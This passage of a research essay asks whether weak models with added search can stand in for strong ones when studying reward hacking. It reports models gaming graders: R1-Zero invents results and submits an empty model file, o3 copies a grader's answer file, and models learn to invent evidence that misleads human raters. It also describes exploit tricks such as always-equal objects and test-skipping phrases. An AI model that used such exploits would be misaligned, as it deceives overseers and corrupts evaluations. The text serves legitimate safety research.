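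Fort states that these were not tests of searching an entire codebase, but many people cited them as if they were. In the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no* (2026), a former penetration tester objects that the models received the relevant code, an explanation of its context and, for the harder flaw, a hint about the mechanism. Mythos had started with the whole project and a general request to find a vulnerability.

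If one of a project's 10,000 functions contains the flaw, a random pick would find it one time in 10,000, so isolating it takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, on Yudkowsky's scale. A scaffold could instead ask a cheap model about every function in turn. The 10,000 calls would be affordable, but if the model wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions, it will produce about 500 false alarms along with the real flaw. A stronger model may be needed to tell them apart.

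Fort later tested for false alarms by showing models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair. Six models were each run three times on each version, and they reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original and in 12 of 18 on the repaired version. Three of the models flagged both versions every time, so their verdicts could not show whether the flaw was present. Only the model with 5.1 billion active parameters was right in all six of its runs. A repaired function closely resembles the flawed one, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower.

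Other companies ran similar tests and got conflicting results. Semgrep gave five models, including leading ones such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a general prompt to find a vulnerability in the file (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). According to the forum post, none found either flaw from the whole file, and most attempts still failed when the prompt named the function. Vidoc Security used a standard procedure that divided the code into chunks (*We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, 2026). Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, but Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw three times and GPT-5.4 never found it. Both companies sell security products, as AISLE does.

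AISLE then tried the search without hand-picked code. Fort's *System Over Model* (2026) describes a simple program that scanned the complete FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels with cheap models and found the FreeBSD flaw again. The forum post notes that he does not claim it found the OpenBSD flaw. For the easier FreeBSD flaw, hand-picking the code therefore seems to have saved mainly mechanical work that a cheap model run in a loop can do. Nobody has shown that a cheap model can find the harder OpenBSD flaw without the selected code and the hint.

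Fort replied to the post with a different comparison. Mythos had found one confirmed vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and after the maintainers fixed it, AISLE's system found six more. This is good evidence that a scaffold built by specialists can matter more than the choice of model. But we can't conclude much from it about weak models, because AISLE has used many models, including Anthropic's.

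### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a scaffold is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40 to 55 problems out of 100, and a model trained with ten times the compute also solves 55 without it. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain on this benchmark is then 10.

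As with equal coverage, equal scores don't show that the small model with the scaffold can stand in for the large one, because the two may have solved different problems. Two sets of 55 problems out of 100 must share at least 10, but the scores don't guarantee any more overlap. If the scaffold is a calculator, the 15 additional problems are probably those with difficult arithmetic, while the larger model may have gained 15 that need a clever proof. The same calculator would have a gain of 1, meaning no benefit, on a benchmark without arithmetic.

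A model that is weaker overall can still do better than a stronger one on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, even though they did better overall. In *HoF-Bench*, the ten models with briefings together found 84 flaws, including 19 that the best model missed.

The total number of successes on a mixed set of problems can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. If both models made a similar number of attempts, Opus 4.6 would need about 90 times as many to match that total. But if both of its successes involved the same flaw, the extra attempts might produce 181 attacks on that flaw and none on the others.

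### Did the scaffold supply the insight or only the attempts?

A developer can test a claim that a scaffold closed the gap between two models by removing what the scaffold's designer knew. The developer lists everything that knowledge contributed, such as the choice of file, a description of the flaw, or a division of the task that only makes sense to someone who knows the solution. They replace each item with what an automatic procedure would have supplied and rerun the weak model with the same number of tokens. If the model still succeeds, the scaffold supplied only the attempts, but if it fails, the insight came from the designer.

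The stronger model should get the same scaffold as the weak one, since otherwise the comparison mixes the scaffold's effect with the difference between the models. Results should be compared problem by problem, and some problems should contain no flaw, because a model that reports a flaw in everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

In the invoice example, a scaffold that shows the weak model which tests failed gives it the information it needs to store answers, and any stronger model would have that information too. If the scaffold also has the model read every file in the project, one at a time, and suggest changes that would raise the score, the model will read the test runner and may alter it far more often than once in a trillion attempts. This would count as the weak model's own discovery, because nobody pointed it to the test runner. If the prompt instead asks the model to look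 for ways to alter the test runner, a success shows only that the model can carry out the exploit.

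## The same proxy optimized by models of different sizes

Researchers can test whether extra optimization can replace model size by giving small and large models the same proxy and comparing how they fail. If more optimization brings a small model to the same result as a large one, both should go through the same stages, with the small model reaching each stage later. In experiments so far, larger models sometimes exploited the proxy sooner and sometimes exploited it less, and in some cases size made almost no difference.

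### Two policies and one reward model

Measuring how far a model has drifted from what people want takes a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the need for them by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Because the large model served as the true objective and the smaller ones as proxies, they could score any answer on both.

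They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in true score. Their data fit two curves:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula still held when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about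 10 nats.

A larger proxy had a smaller β, so it withstood more optimization. To test whether policy size also matters, they optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less. They found that both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL, although they had thought the larger policy might run into the proxy's flaws substantially sooner. The gap between proxy and true scores was also almost the same for the two policies. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

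This is probably the most encouraging result for studying a small model in place of a large one. A developer could have used the small policy to estimate how far the large one could move before its answers got worse, and how much the proxy would overstate their quality. The result supports the claim of equal damage, but it doesn't show that the two policies used the same exploits, because it compares their scores, not the content of their answers.

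Policies of different sizes can need different amounts of training to reach the same KL. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less from its starting point than the smaller one. It presumably needed more steps than the smaller policy to reach its peak in this experiment.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest a possible reason for the missing size effect. Reinforcement learning of this kind resembles Bayesian updating, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A larger policy may simply be a better prior, because it models the human-written training examples more accurately, while the evidence stays the same. They also caution that they tried only two sizes and that a trend might appear with more. (They mention a conflict with other internal findings at OpenAI, but it concerns how much training data reward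 models of different sizes need.)

### A large policy that declines sooner

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) did find that size mattered. The study trained Qwen3 models to write short stories. At each step, the model wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked the better one, and the update made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. Some judges answered directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories.

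With a reasoning judge, the gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy's rating peaked around step 320. The ratings of the 1.7-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of the recorded runs, which lasted about 460 steps.

The decline appears to come from the policy increasingly exploiting its proxy. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the two judges' scales aren't comparable. A 301-point drop on the gold scale means the gold evaluator would prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 about 85% of the time.

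These results fit the idea that smaller models reach the same failure later. Going from 8 to 4 billion parameters multiplied the time to the peak by about 2.5. If the same factor applied to every halving, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy would peak at around step 970 and the smallest at around step 3,800. But these estimates extrapolate from only two points. A peak at the end of a run may mean that the policy was still improving, and it might have levelled off afterwards without declining. Raychev and colleagues continued some runs but did not rate them on the same scale.

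The timing of the peaks is also uncertain, because Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once and the ratings fluctuate. In one 4-billion-parameter run, the gold rating changed by 128 points in ten steps. The 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak, so even if the smaller policies eventually declined, they might do so from a lower level and through different exploits.

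The pattern disappeared with judges that answered directly. Larger policies got higher gold ratings, and the policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters peaked at steps 420 and 450. The gold evaluator also answers directly and may share these judges' weaknesses, so its ratings don't establish that the judges were harder to exploit. At the peak of one such run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. Policies trained with direct-answer judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to show which kind of judge led to better stories.

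### Larger networks and longer training in simulations

The traffic simulation in the first section, where larger networks stopped the merging car, comes from a broader set of experiments by Pan and colleagues. They built nine flawed proxies in four environments: road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game, and insulin dosing. They mainly varied the size of the policy network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also varied three other resources, each in a single environment.

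| What they increased | Where | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All four environments | Generally rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Training steps | Atari game | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Accuracy of observations | Epidemic | Roughly constant | Fell slightly |

For four of the five proxies where larger networks did harm, the true score dropped abruptly as the behaviour changed. In the epidemic simulation, the policy set the strictness of social-distancing rules, and the proxy left out their political consequences. Larger networks tightened the rules before hospitals filled up. This kept intensive-care use and average strictness low, but it imposed restrictions when the public could see little reason for them. In the insulin example, the true score didn't drop abruptly. Larger networks lowered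 the patient's risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

These experiments don't show that longer training reproduces the effect of larger size. Pan and colleagues varied training length only in the Atari game, where the player flies a plane over a river and the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Longer training eventually lowered the true score there, but larger networks did not. They didn't train small networks for longer on the traffic or epidemic tasks, where size did make a difference.

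The traffic exploit would have been a good candidate for such a test. Keeping a car stationary is simple enough that even a small network could probably represent it. If so, the small networks may just not have found the exploit, and more training or exploration might have helped. The epidemic exploit seems to require better timing, and a small network might never learn it, however long it trained.

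### Where larger models exploit the proxy less

In SpecBench, the set of programming tasks from the first section, stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

Deliberate exploits such as the hash-table compiler were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together, and weaker models wrote more of these. Better programming skill is an obvious remedy for these failures, so the trend is weak evidence about exploits that an agent has to devise.

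One exception to the trend is Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a strong model, which had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies. Because the models come from several companies and ran in different scaffolds, Zhao and colleagues can't separate the effect of capability from that of training.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by training four Qwen3-VL models of different sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. Another also checked the answer for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model judged whether each output showed reward hacking and whether it was worse than what the model being tested produced before reinforcement learning.

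| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, reward for form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Hacking, reward that also checks the answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Worse than before training, reward that also checks the answer | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, but with the form-only reward, most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, this reward still made 54.9% of outputs worse than before training. That share is measured against each model's own starting point, so a large model that starts with good answers can lose quality without producing anything the judge would call hacking.

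Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. Under this reward, the effect of model size depended on the training algorithm, so testing only one algorithm could have been misleading. With GRPO, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, the rate stayed at 67% to 68%, while the share of harmless questions that got worse answers rose from 79.5% at 2 billion parameters to 86.1% at 8 billion. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5%.

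### The same rate of exploitation at three sizes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that model size had almost no effect on one measure of exploitation. They trained models to answer medical questions, and the proxy was a checklist for each question, graded by the inexpensive model GPT-4o-mini. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers as a reference. The measure, calculated every 25 steps, was the share of checklist items newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that all three reference models rejected.

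For a policy with 7 billion parameters, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. All three ended with similar proxy scores, but the larger policies got higher scores from the reference models.

Whether size appears to matter therefore depends on the measure. The larger policies had similar proxy scores but higher reference scores, so the gap between the two was smaller for them, as in SpecBench. The exploitation rate is calculated only from newly credited items, so it doesn't reflect how many items a policy already satisfied honestly. Two studies of the same models could disagree about the effect of size because one reports the gap and the other the exploitation rate.

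The timing of the peaks doesn't match Raychev and colleagues' results, either. The reference score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one, and step 400 for the 32-billion one. Step 400 was the largest policy's last checkpoint, so that policy may still have been improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the grading errors into types for their main runs, all of which used the 7-billion-parameter policy. In 36% of the errors, GPT-4o-mini or a stronger grader gave credit for an item that required several things when the answer contained only some of them. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The proportions barely changed during training. They didn't report the same breakdown for the larger policies, so we can't tell from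 the equal rates whether the exploits were the same.

With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the 7-billion-parameter policy's exploitation rate did not rise and stayed between 15% and 21%, so replacing the grader mattered much more than changing the size of the policy.

### The same size with different training

Training can also change how often models of the same size hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks, such as searching server logs and building a data pipeline, that had both an honest solution and shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. Both started from the same 671-billion-parameter base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

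In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a model, evaluate it and report the results. It read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible results and submitted an empty model file.

The exact ratio between the two models is uncertain because V3's figure may depend on a single exploit. The percentages match 1 and 25 exploits in 180 tasks, which is the number of tasks per model if every step in a chain of tasks counts separately. The two models' training also differed in ways other than reinforcement learning, so Thaman describes the result as strong evidence of an association.

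Still, if two models of the same size can differ this much, a gap between a small model from one developer and a large model from another may have little to do with size. Pan, Raychev, Yao, Mahmoud and their colleagues avoid most of this problem by training models of different sizes in nearly the same way.

### Does an easier honest solution explain the disagreement?

One possible explanation is that stronger models find honest solutions more easily, which reduces hacking, but also find difficult exploits more easily, which increases it. The overall result would then depend on which effect is larger for a given task and proxy.

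Suppose a pass/fail test accepts both honest solutions and exploits. Let h be the probability that one attempt is an honest solution and e the probability that it is an exploit. The share of passing attempts that are exploits is e/(h + e). As models get stronger, this share falls if h grows by a larger factor than e, and rises if e does. The following numbers are made up.

| | Honest solution | Exploit | Exploits among passing attempts |
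|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task, weak model | 10% | 3% | 23% |
| Routine task, strong model | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| Very hard task, weak model | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Very hard task, strong model | 2% | 6% | 75% |

The strong model is better at finding both honest solutions and exploits on both tasks. On the routine task, its advantage is mostly in honest solutions. On the very hard task, honest solutions remain rare even for the strong model, but it fairly often produces an exploit that the weak model almost never does.

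SpecBench fits this explanation well because an honest program can pass every visible test, so a model that can write one has no need for an exploit. The 90th-percentile gap also grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, as we would expect if the honest solution becomes harder to reach. However, program length explains only about a fifth of the variation. Thaman likewise found that models that hacked almost never on standard tasks hacked more on harder versions.

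In the traffic example, small networks had already found the honest solution of letting the car merge, but larger networks stopped the car instead because that scored higher. An accessible honest solution therefore protects against an exploit only if it scores about as well. This is possible with a test suite, where a correct program gets full marks. It's less likely when the proxy has no maximum score, because a strong optimizer can keep looking for something that scores even higher.

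With this amendment, the explanation also fits the epidemic simulation, where the exploit took skill and outscored the honest policy. It is also consistent with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's result if even the smaller policy could easily produce the answers that their proxies overrated. But they didn't measure how hard those answers were to produce, so we can't count this as a successful prediction.

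Other results fit less well:

- Refusing every question takes no skill, and Yao and colleagues' form-only reward favoured refusal over an honest answer. We would therefore expect size to make little difference, yet hacking fell by more than half. The larger models may have started with a stronger habit of answering, which the training did not fully remove.
- Under the reward for one exact refusal phrase, an honest answer never paid. Hacking stayed about the same across sizes with GRPO and RLOO, as expected, but fell with DAPO.
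- The larger policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment were better at satisfying the checklists honestly, and the exploits were as easy as leaving out part of an item. The exploitation rate should have fallen with size, but it didn't.
- Raychev and colleagues' policies faced the same writing task with both kinds of judge, but the larger policies declined sooner with only one of them. Perhaps the reasoning judge's flaws took more skill to exploit, but nobody has tested this.

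The explanation is also too flexible as it stands, because none of these groups measured h and e separately for models of different sizes. Without those measurements, we can fit it to almost any result by choosing the values afterwards. The explanation seems most reliable for pass/fail tests that a correct solution can fully satisfy.

If it is right, extra search is limited in what it can do. On the very hard task in the table, the weak model will almost certainly pass within a few hundred attempts, but only 1% of its passing solutions will be exploits, compared with 75% for the strong model. As in the invoice example, more attempts won't change the weak model's 1% share, and reinforcement learning will probably favour the honest solutions, which are about 100 times as common.

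Zhao and colleagues' search experiments show a similar limit for a weak model that starts with too many faulty programs. The gap between visible and hidden scores never disappeared as the search continued, and the largest gaps often grew. OpenCode, the scaffold they used to run the open-weight models, had the largest typical gap for most of the search. More steps gave these models more chances to fix individual features, but didn't reliably produce the well-integrated programs that stronger models wrote.

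## Exploits that require knowledge or understanding

A weak model may almost never produce an exploit because it lacks a fact, such as the name of a function in the grading software, or because it doesn't understand what the proxy checks. More attempts can make up for either, but the number needed may be far more than anyone could run, which is a good reason to doubt that broader search can replace understanding. However, a model can often read or learn the missing fact, or use an exploit that doesn't need it.

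### What a missing fact costs

Suppose an exploit works only if a program calls a hidden function by its exact name, which has eight lowercase letters. There are 26⁸, or about 2 × 10¹¹, possible names, so a model that picks letters at random needs about that many guesses on average. A model that remembers the name well enough to get it right half the time needs about two.

| What the model knows | Average number of guesses | Missing bits |
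|---|---|---|
| Only that the name has eight lowercase letters | 209 billion | 37.6 |
| The first four letters | 457,000 | 18.8 |
| That it is one of 1,000 common function names | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| The name, but only half the time | 2 | 1.0 |

The number of missing bits is the base-two logarithm of the number of guesses, as in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One bit of knowledge can at most double the chance that a guess is right, so each missing bit can double the number of guesses needed. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd prove a similar limit for devices that control physical systems. Each bit a device gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy, or uncertainty about its state, by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

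The same reasoning applies to methods. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes a result by Levin and Solomonoff about a universal solver, a single procedure that can solve any instance of a task by searching through possible programs. If the best program for the task takes ℓ bits to write down and runs in time T, the universal solver needs at most

2^ℓ × T.

The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the particular instance, but it can be enormous. For a program of only 50 bits, about as long as six characters of text, the factor is about 10¹⁵. Search can therefore replace understanding in principle, but it would usually need more compute than anyone could obtain.

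Learning reduces the amount of search needed by making useful programs more likely from the start. The system in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002) gives each candidate program a share of the search time no larger than the program's prior probability. It also stores code that solved earlier tasks and can reuse it in later ones. After practising on simpler tasks, it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. A stronger language model has a similar advantage over a weaker one. If the strong model has to guess 5 bits of an exploit and the weak one has to guess 30, the weak model needs 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as many attempts.

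### Facts that a model knows but doesn't produce

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that when a language model gives a wrong or unsure answer, the correct answer often still ranks high in its probabilities for the next word. In such cases, a few more samples may be enough to produce the correct answer.

Even 1,000 samples are sometimes not enough to get a correct answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the correct answer to the list and ranked the candidates with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer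 above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

So a model can encode a fact that it almost never outputs when sampled. When Gekhman and colleagues let the classifier choose among the sampled answers, accuracy improved by 12% relative to the model's single most likely answer. A further 40% improvement was out of reach because the correct answers were not among the samples. A weak model that needs a function name might therefore do better by ranking every name in the software library than by drawing more samples. This would work only if a person or tool could supply a list that contains the right name.

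### Reading, learning or avoiding the fact

The calculation with 2 × 10¹¹ guesses assumes that the model can only guess, but an agent with access to files can often look up the answer. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. The agent listed the task directory, found a file with the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them in two tool calls. The task description hadn't mentioned the file. When Thaman removed access to it, the same agent solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, simple protections like this cut the rate of exploits by 88%.

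Models don't always look for exploits, though. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models text games and a file system in which they had planted the answer. For the word-guessing game Wordle, they hid it at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the file was in the model's starting directory, so a single command would have listed it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5 read the answer in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five. The other three models also read it less often as it became harder to find.

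Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5 could clearly run one command, so lack of skill wasn't the obstacle. On a set of five games whose source code contained a bug, Qwen3.6-plus exploited the bug in 50% of runs and Kimi-K2.5 in 40%. Whether a weak model finds a readable fact may therefore depend on whether it happens to look, and extra search can make that more likely. In another version of the experiment, three other models kept their memory through ten games of Wordle and often discovered the answer file only after several games. Once a model had read the file, it almost always read it again.

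A model can also get the fact from feedback. If the grader in the function-name example reports which letters are correct, the model can find the name in at most 26 guesses by trying "aaaaaaaa", "bbbbbbbb" and so on and combining the results. If the grader reports only how many letters at the start of the name are correct, the search takes at most 208 guesses. Partial credit keeps these searches short, as it does for the twelve-step exploit in the section on tree search. If the grader only accepts or rejects the complete name, each failed guess eliminates only one of 209 billion possibilities.

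The model can also use an exploit that doesn't need the fact. Which exploit it uses may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether the proxy has a serious flaw, but it does matter to one who wants to know what a stronger model would do. In the invoice example, finding the stored answers reveals nothing about the altered test runner.

### Sorting exploits by what they demand

Exploits differ in the kind of knowledge they require, and so does the search most likely to find them.

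| What the exploit demands | Example | Added search most likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Only luck | An AI judge accepts "{" as an answer | Many samples or random mutation |
| A technical fact about the evaluator | The grader skips its tests if the program contains a certain phrase | Tools for reading files, or sampling if the model half-remembers the fact |
| An understanding of what the evaluator checks | The grader never opens the submitted model, so an empty file passes | Reinforcement learning, or guided search if near misses score higher |
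| An understanding of a human judge | An argument cites invented statistics | Reinforcement learning on human ratings or a reward model that imitates them |
| A long plan whose parts score nothing alone | The agent finds an encrypted answer, finds the key elsewhere, and decrypts it | Training on the separate skills, or a scaffold that divides the work |

Oddities that need only luck are the easiest for a weak model to find, because it needs no idea why one of them works.

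Guessing and looking differ most when an exploit depends on a technical fact. One grader in a test set discussed below skips all its tests if the program contains a particular phrase of 25 capital letters and underscores. Finding the phrase by random typing would take about 6 × 10³⁵ attempts, while an agent that can read the grader's code only has to open the file. A language model that can't read the code would do better than random typing because the phrase is made of ordinary English words, but it would have no reason to prefer this phrase to countless others.

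The same exploit can therefore be easy or practically impossible for a weak model, depending on what it can read. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code. It also advises against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, and declines to infer a general effect of model size from rates measured on different models. Roth and colleagues' results support this caution. GLM-5.1 read a leaked file containing its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs of the two-player games, but read the planted answer in only 10% of runs of the single-player games. o3 never read the opponent's instructions but read the planted answer in 29% of runs.

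A model can also know a fact without knowing how to use it. Reading a planted answer reliably helped models win, but exploiting a bug in a game's code sometimes didn't. Roth and colleagues suggest that in some cases the models didn't understand how to use the bug to win.

Long plans are the hardest for a broad search to find, because the search gets no credit until every part is in place. In the table's example, the hardest of the six Wordle levels, the key and the encrypted file are each useless without the other. A weak model might still succeed if other training had made it good at searching directories and decrypting files, or if the scaffold told it to list everything it found and look for connections. But a scaffold designed around this plan would itself supply the understanding, as hand-picked code did in the tests on security flaws.

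### Weak models that learned to mislead people

An older experiment suggests that a weak model can learn some ways to exploit a human judge without the good understanding of people that this seems to require. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with seven billion parameters using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimizes a model against a stand-in for human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

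For the programming model, the reward depended on the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two reward models trained on human judgements. Once the models were trained, people had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

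The models barely became more accurate, but human evaluators approved their outputs more often. Evaluators accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. For question answering, which used two reward models, they accepted 65% and 70% of wrong answers, up from 41% and 47%. The question-answering model learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed evaluators' tests it had never seen. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58% of it.

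Neither model needed a theory of human psychology, because the rewards already reflected people's weaknesses and training favoured whatever exploited them. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can replace some kinds of understanding, though it can only teach a model about human weaknesses that the reward shares. Wen and colleagues didn't test larger models, so we can't infer from their results whether a much more persuasive model would have misled people in the same ways.

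### When understanding appears during training

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracked how a model's understanding of its evaluator developed. The researchers used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 coding model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems. The proxy evaluator was an incomplete set of tests, and the gold evaluator was a complete set. A program could cheat the proxy in three ways: by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by exiting early in a way that counted as success, or by adding a configuration file that changes how the testing tool works. The model saw only the problem statement.

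At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with submitted solutions. They asked the model whether each solution solves the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass despite failing the task. Two other language models rated the answers. In the table, an ability appears when its score first crosses a fixed threshold. Hacking counts as sustained when at least 25% of the model's outputs pass the proxy and fail the gold evaluator at two checkpoints in a row.

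| Ability or behaviour | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting what the evaluator would accept | 47 |
| Reasoning about how a wrong solution could pass | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 |

The model could therefore explain exploits about 60 steps before it used them regularly, but it occasionally used them before it understood them. At step 40, for example, it returned the object that equals anything and regarded this as a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the same trick didn't solve the problem but noted that the tests would accept it. Across the fixed set of exploits, the share that the model's reasoning treated as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it recognized as failures rose from 11% to 74%.

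Beigi and colleagues tested whether this understanding contributes to hacking by removing the directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. The hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on programming tasks without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The effect wasn't limited to hacking, since honest but incomplete solutions also became rarer and ordinary failures more common.

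The questions may have made the understanding look more spontaneous than it was. One mentions a limited evaluator, and another asks how a solution could pass despite failing. A model that can answer when pointed towards a flaw may not look for the flaw by itself. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the exploit knowledge they could draw out with questions was missing from the model's reasoning during training. They interpret this as knowledge the model had but didn't express, though leading questions could explain part of the difference.

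A repeat of the experiment used smaller models and the same training budget. The understanding score is the share of exploits for which the model answered all three questions well.

| Model size | Understanding score at the end | Hacking rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, because substantial hacking appeared only in models that also developed a substantial understanding of the evaluator. Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold precisely. The comparison between the two larger models is also uncertain. The score of 0.62 matches the one they report elsewhere for a 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.74. The 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, so some of the difference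 between the two may come from tuning.

All sizes had the same training budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smallest model would have caught up with more steps. Its 8% hacking rate would give about 20 exploits in a batch of 256 answers, which should be plenty for GRPO to reinforce. The model may have needed longer, or most of its exploits may have been ordinary bugs that the tests missed, each specific to one problem, so that rewarding one didn't make others more likely. A much longer run with a count of each kind of exploit could distinguish between these explanations.

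Understanding wasn't sufficient for hacking, either. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had the highest understanding score in these comparisons, 0.82, but a hacking rate of only 0.48. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking.

### Early exploits that look accidental

In a 2026 study, the non-profit research group EleutherAI looked for early signs that a model will learn to use an exploit regularly. It built programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a flawed grader, a secure grader, and a hint, disguised as something like a debugging log, that contains enough information to carry out the exploit. The group fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some exploit types and tested it on others.

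At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts contained only two exploits. One got the grader to pass the expected answer to the program as an extra argument, and the other used the phrase that switches off the tests. Four other types didn't appear until checkpoint 25 or later. These were generally more complicated. One searches the running program's memory for the expected answers, for instance, though another just supplies a checking function that always approves. By the last checkpoint, the model used these four types in 44% of attempts.

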